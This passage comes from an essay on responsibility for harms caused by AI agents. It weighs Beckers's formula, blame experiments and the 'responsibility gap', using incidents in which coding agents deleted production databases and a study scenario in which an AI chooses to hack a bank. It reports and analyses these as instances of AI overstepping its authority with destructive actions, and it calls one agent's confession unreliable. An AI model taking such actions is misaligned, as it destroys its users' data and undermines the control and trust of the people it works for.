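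Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Their definition can distinguish the user who asks for a deletion from the outsider who plants the same instruction, which the degree of responsibility cannot do. In a footnote, they say that what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls "blame" roughly corresponds to their blameworthiness together with intention.

Beckers objects to judging responsibility only by the probability of the outcome. Suppose two agents each send a delete request at the same moment, each request is sufficient on its own, and each agent is certain that the other will send one. Neither thinks its own request makes the deletion more likely, so neither is responsible on the account he attributes to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. He calls such a result unacceptable. His own definition also holds an agent responsible if the agent could have lowered the probability of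 *causing* the outcome without making the outcome more likely. Both agents could have done that by sending nothing.

The order of the two requirements matters, and Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first. In another of his examples, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will set off a bomb. If the assassin presses his own switch, the bomb is certain to explode, but because of how the detonators are wired, the probability that his own choice will be a cause of the explosion falls from 60% to 40%. If he aimed only to avoid being a cause, he would press the switch.

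His degree of responsibility combines the two. If *a* is the action, *a′* is the best alternative under these rules and *O* is the outcome, then for an agent that meets his conditions

d = [P(O | a) − P(O | a′)] + α max(0, P(a causes O) − P(a′ causes O)).

The probabilities are those the agent assigns, and the second pair is calculated assuming that the agent takes the named action. α is the weight given to causing the outcome. For the two agents that are certain, the first part is 0 and the second is α.

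This formula matches one finding about human judgment. Suppose two agents each send a request that is sufficient for a deletion. One usually deletes things, the other hardly ever does, and both know this. The first expected its own request to make the difference, so the formula gives it a higher degree of responsibility. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people also assigned more responsibility to the one who acted typically in such cases. When the outcome needed both actions, people assigned more to the one who acted untypically, as the formula does.

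The formula agrees less well with Carro and Lagnado's results. Beckers assumes that an AI system has control over any action that results from its program running correctly. On that view, an AI that hacks a bank on a user's orders has as much control as one that chooses to hack on its own. Participants gave the first a blame rating of 47.5 and the second 73.8. Beckers adopts this minimal condition to avoid the debate about free will, which is reasonable for a definition that programmers can use. But the condition leaves out the freedom to refuse, which seems to be what participants cared about.

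The belief condition is the hardest to apply in the PocketOS case. If the agent assigned some probability to destroying production data and knew that it could ask, it met Beckers's conditions, but the only direct evidence that it did is its unreliable confession. The conditions are easier to apply to Railway, which controlled its API. The deletion depended on the API's immediate response, and the 48-hour delay in Railway's own dashboard suggests the company knew of a safer alternative. Beckers adds that responsibility in his sense comes before blame, which also depends on how good or bad the outcome was and how burdensome the alternatives would have been.

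### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that autonomous systems create a responsibility gap. They reason that the people who deploy such a system aren't responsible for what it does because they can't control or foresee it, and that the system isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible. A harm may then have many causes without anyone being responsible for it. Hu and colleagues describe a version with several suppliers, in which each of an agent's add-on skills passes its own safety review but the combination breaks a regulation. No single supplier could have found the problem by checking its own part.

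Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a gap, because participants still held human actors causally responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the argument for a gap is about whether anyone meets the conditions for responsibility, and people may hold a developer responsible who doesn't meet them. The developer in each story had also done something wrong, either by ignoring a warning or by failing to test. A story about a careful developer would have given better evidence, but none of the five studies included one. The user's causal rating was also much lower when the AI chose the crime, as someone who believed in a gap for users would expect.

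Strict liability can guarantee the victim compensation without settling the moral question. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if it did everything it reasonably could, just as a captain answers for what happens on his ship whether or not he caused it. Beckers uses the captain as an example of responsibility without causation, and sets that kind of responsibility aside. AB 316 does less to close the gap, because a careful developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

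The size of the gap also depends on what people have already learned. Before the first widely reported deletions, a small company might not have known that a coding agent could destroy its live database. After the Replit and PocketOS incidents, a company that gives an agent a token with full authority can hardly claim ignorance. It may not foresee exactly how it will lose a volume, but it knows enough to choose a narrower token or a system that requires confirmation before deleting data.
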